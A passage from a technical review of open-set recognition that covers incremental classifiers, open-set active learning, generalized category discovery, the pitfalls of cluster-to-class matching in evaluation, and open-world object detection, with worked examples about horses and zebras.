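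Bendale and Boult tested this on the 2010 version of ImageNet, using older hand-designed image features. They learned W from 200 classes, which took 22 hours, then added 300 more classes in three steps. When tested on 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the algorithm was almost 74% better than the nearest class mean classifier. That classifier gets every unknown image wrong, so it could not have scored above 50%. A system that rejected everything would have scored 50%, so when tuning τ, Bendale and Boult considered only values that kept recall at 90% or more. When the test contained no unknown classes, the two methods performed about equally well.

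Both methods did better when they learned W from 200 classes than from 50, so updates that need little computation depend on good initial features. The experiment also assumed perfect labels for every added class. Bendale and Boult warn that errors would compound if the system learned from its own predictions instead.

### Updating only the nearby examples

The Extreme Value Machine, which sets each training example's accepted region by its distance to other classes, is harder to update. A new class can change the nearest neighbours of any stored example, and refitting every example is slow. In *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*, Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022) also store each example's distance to the farthest neighbour used in its fit. A new image changes the fit only if it lies closer than that. If a new zebra image lands that close to a stored horse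 image, the system refits the horse image's region, but it doesn't need to refit the region of a distant cat image.

This shortcut gives the same model as retraining on everything, provided the system has not discarded any examples. In a test on faces, it cut average training time by a factor of 28. Adding the last group of people took 0.7 seconds instead of 27. The savings shrink when many images arrive at once. On handwritten digits, the share of stored examples that needed refitting ranged from 0.56% (five images per batch and five neighbours per fit) to 99.5% (250 of each).

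Koch and colleagues also limited how many examples the system keeps per class, choosing those that best cover the rest. With ten per class on CIFAR-100, classifying the test images took 2.4 seconds instead of 14.7. The system recognized known classes better than the original method did when it accepted 10% or 1% of unknown images as known, and about as well at 0.1%.

### Which images should people label?

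People can seldom label everything a system collects, so active learning chooses the images whose labels should help most, often those with the least certain predictions. If the collection includes unknown classes, this rule tends to pick images from those classes. Lyu and Beksi (2026), in *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification*, found that it could do worse than choosing at random.

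One system for choosing which images to label first removes those that are probably unknown. It filters them by energy, the energy score with its sign reversed, which is high when all the logits are low. Training lowers the energy of labelled known images and raises that of the 5% of unlabelled images with the highest energy, which stand in for unknowns. The system then picks uncertain images from those that remain. In tests with 1,500 new labels per round, it produced more accurate classifiers than four earlier open-set methods. A version without the filter did worse than random selection.

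The aim here is to improve recognition of the existing classes, so labelling an image from an unknown class, such as a zebra, is treated as wasted effort. A biologist looking for new species would want to see many of the images that this filter removes. Labels for unknown images can also help with the known classes. In *Revisiting Unknowns*, Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026) used 40 known and 60 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Training an extra output layer on the true classes of the labelled unknowns raised accuracy on the known classes, but merging them all into one "unknown" class could lower it.

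Annotators may mark a zebra only as "unknown". Zong and colleagues therefore cluster the labelled images by their CLIP features and use the clusters as stand-in classes. To choose the number of clusters, they compute an F-measure for each known class and for "unknown" and multiply these scores, so one badly matched class lowers the whole result. When choosing the next images to label, the system subtracts the highest logit of any stand-in class from the highest logit of any known class. It favours images with a large difference, which are likely to belong to known classes, and among these it picks moderately uncertain ones.

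### Finding classes without labels

Clustering can also replace the labelling step. In novel category discovery, which Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman introduced in 2019, a system uses what it learned from labelled classes to group unlabelled images of new ones. For example, a network can learn from labelled cats and dogs to predict whether two pictures show the same kind of animal. Its predictions for pairs of unlabelled pictures then indicate which ones belong together. The survey *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) lists accuracies on 50 new CIFAR-100 classes of 35.9% for the 2019 method and 68.2% for a 2024 one.

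These methods assume that every unlabelled image belongs to a new class, but rejected images are usually a mixture. If a system rejects 600 images of zebras, which are new to it, and 900 of 18,000 images of known animals (5%), then 60% of the rejected images show known classes. *Generalized Category Discovery* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-part method that allows for such a mixture.

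The first is contrastive training of a vision transformer that has already learned general features without labels. For each image, the network processes two randomly distorted versions, with feature vectors z and z′, and minimises

−log(e^(z·z′ ÷ t) ÷ Σ e^(z·zₙ ÷ t))

where the sum runs over the other images in the batch, including the second version, and t is a constant. This pulls the two versions together and pushes other images away. A second loss does the same for labelled images that share a class. The first has a weight of 0.65 and the second 0.35, and only the first uses the unlabelled images.

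The second part is a modified version of k-means. Standard k-means groups images by alternating between assigning each image to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its images. In the modified version, labelled horses must stay in the horse cluster, while an unlabelled image can join any cluster, known or new.

The third part estimates the number of classes by running ordinary k-means with different numbers of clusters and keeping the number that best reproduces the labelled classes. Too few clusters may group horses with dogs, and too many may split horses across several clusters.

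The table compares this method with UNO+, an adapted novel category discovery method that uses a trained classifier instead of clustering. Each accuracy cell gives the percentage for known classes first, then for new ones. Both methods were given the true number of classes, not the estimate.

| Images | True number of classes | Estimate | UNO+ | Vaze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 98.3 / 53.8 | 97.9 / 88.2 |
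| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100 | 80.6 / 47.2 | 76.2 / 66.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 109 | 95.0 / 57.9 | 89.8 / 66.3 |
| Birds | 200 | 231 | 49.0 / 28.1 | 56.6 / 48.7 |
| Cars | 196 | 230 | 70.5 / 18.6 | 57.6 / 29.9 |
| Dried plants (Herbarium 19) | 683 | 520 | 53.7 / 14.7 | 51.0 / 27.0 |

Clustering did better than the classifier on new classes in every row, but usually somewhat worse on known classes. Vaze and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier overfitting to the labelled classes.

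### How matching can hide mistakes

Clusters don't come with class labels, so researchers must match each one to a class before they can measure accuracy. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching that assigns the most images to their correct class. For the standard measure, they match clusters to the known and new classes together.

This is reasonable when no output has a fixed meaning, but many recent methods have outputs trained with labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, show what can go wrong. With their numbers applied to horses (known) and zebras (new), the system's results might be:

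| System's output | Horses | Zebras |
|---|---|---|
| "Horse" | 7 | 46 |
| New cluster | 44 | 5 |

If the output "horse" is taken to mean horse, the system is right on 12 of 102 images. The matching algorithm swaps the meanings of the two outputs, which raises the count to 90. Wang and colleagues found that such swaps could overstate accuracy on new classes by up to 25.63 percentage points on fine-grained datasets such as Herbarium 19, though the effect was negligible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. They instead keep the meanings of the known outputs fixed and match only the new outputs to classes.

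Vaze and colleagues had observed a related effect on CIFAR-100. Keeping labelled images in their clusters lowered measured accuracy on known classes from 78.3% to 76.2% and raised it on new classes from 56.6% to 66.5%. They suggest that the algorithm had assigned some clean clusters to new classes because this raised overall accuracy.

### Progress since 2022

Scores have risen substantially, partly because of better encoders. On the bird images, replacing DINO with DINOv2 raised the 2022 method's overall accuracy from 51.3% to 71.9%, according to a survey by He and colleagues. The best method in the survey, HypCD, which represents features in a curved space suited to hierarchies of classes, reached 90.7% with DINOv2. Most methods are still tested on images from the unlabelled set they were trained on, and many require the number of classes in advance.

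Choosing features that improve recognition of known classes can make new classes harder to discover. In *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) separated the directions in which a trained network's features vary most from the rest. On CIFAR-100, using only these main directions raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points but lowered it on new classes by 24.7. The main directions were evidently dominated by features that separate known classes, such as horses and dogs, while details that could reveal a new class, such as zebras, remained in the other directions.

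As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train the main directions with labels and the remaining ones without. Adding this to an existing method, SimGCD, raised accuracy on the bird images from 65.6% to 76.6% for known classes and from 57.7% to 60.9% for new ones. Reversing the roles raised accuracy on new classes further, to 63.2%, so it is less clear than the analysis suggests which directions should be trained with labels. They also used the standard matching, whose error on fine-grained images can be larger than these gains on new classes.

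### New objects within a scene

An object detector has to find unknown objects before anyone can label or group them. In *Towards Open World Object Detection*, Joseph and colleagues (2021) began with 20 labelled classes and added 20 more in each of three later steps. Their detector takes proposed boxes that probably contain an object but overlap no labelled one, and trains on them as "unknown". This pseudo-labelling counteracts detectors' usual tendency to treat unlabelled objects as background, but it can also teach the detector to mistake background, such as a patch of wall, for an object.

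Contrastive clustering then pulls the features of each class, including "unknown", towards a class average and away from the other averages. After each step, the detector trains again on a small stored set of examples from old and new classes. Koch and colleagues consider such retraining too demanding for small devices.

The evaluation was seriously flawed because the detector separated known from unknown boxes using energy distributions fitted to validation images in which the unknown objects were labelled. A deployed system would not have those labels. The test images also had labels for only 80 classes, so a correct box around an object of any other class had no label to match.

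Joseph and colleagues' detector gives all unknown objects the same label and leaves people to name them. A later system by Zhong and colleagues, according to He and colleagues, clusters the boxes around unknown objects into new classes.

### How a missed zebra distorts the new class

Suppose 1,000 zebras pass a camera, and their features lie along a line at distances spread evenly from 4 to 14 units from the horse mean. If the system accepts anything within 8 units as a horse, it accepts 400 of the zebras. The 600 it rejects are the least horse-like, with an average distance of 11, compared with 9 for all the zebras.

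Even if people label all 600 rejected inputs correctly, the new zebra mean is wrong. A nearest-mean classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two class means, so the boundary is at 5.5 instead of 4.5. The classifier therefore labels 15% of future zebras as horses, compared with 5% if it had learned from an unbiased sample.

The 400 accepted zebras can also make the classifier worse. If the system treats its own labels as correct and averages those zebras with 1,600 real horses, the horse mean moves 1.2 units towards the zebras, the dividing point moves to 6.1, and the share of zebras labelled as horses rises to 21%. Clustering the rejected images more accurately would not fix either error. People would also have to check some of the accepted images, or the system would have to cluster accepted and rejected images together, as generalized category discovery does.

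### One new class or several?

A cluster of rejected zebra images might be one new class, or three if the user wants to tell zebra species apart. The images alone don't determine which. Vaze and colleagues argue that the labelled classes define the level of detail, since the same car photographs could be labelled by manufacturer, model or variant. Their estimate of the number of classes therefore depends on how well the clusters reproduce the labelled classes. It can still be misleading if the known classes are at mixed levels, such as "horse" alongside individual dog breeds.

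In scenes with several objects, a system also needs to know which ones matter. He and colleagues suggest that this could depend on the user's interests. For plants, the species still has to be described after a cluster is found. Vaze and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80,000 plant species remain undiscovered and that it takes roughly 35 years between collecting a plant and describing its species by hand.

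### Forgetting the old classes

Training a network only on newly found zebras can change the features it uses for horses and make it worse at recognising horses. The nearest non-outlier algorithm avoids this by keeping its features fixed, but those features may not capture stripes. Even with fixed features, adding a new class can cause the classifier to assign inputs from an old class to the new one. Koch and colleagues give the example of leopards and jaguars, which may share part of the feature space.

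One measure of forgetting in He and colleagues' survey is the largest difference between a system's initial accuracy on known classes and its accuracy on them at any later step. If accuracy starts at 90% and then goes to 84%, 80% and 86%, forgetting is 10 points. The measure ignores the direction of the change, so a system that improved from 80% to 90% would also score 10 points.
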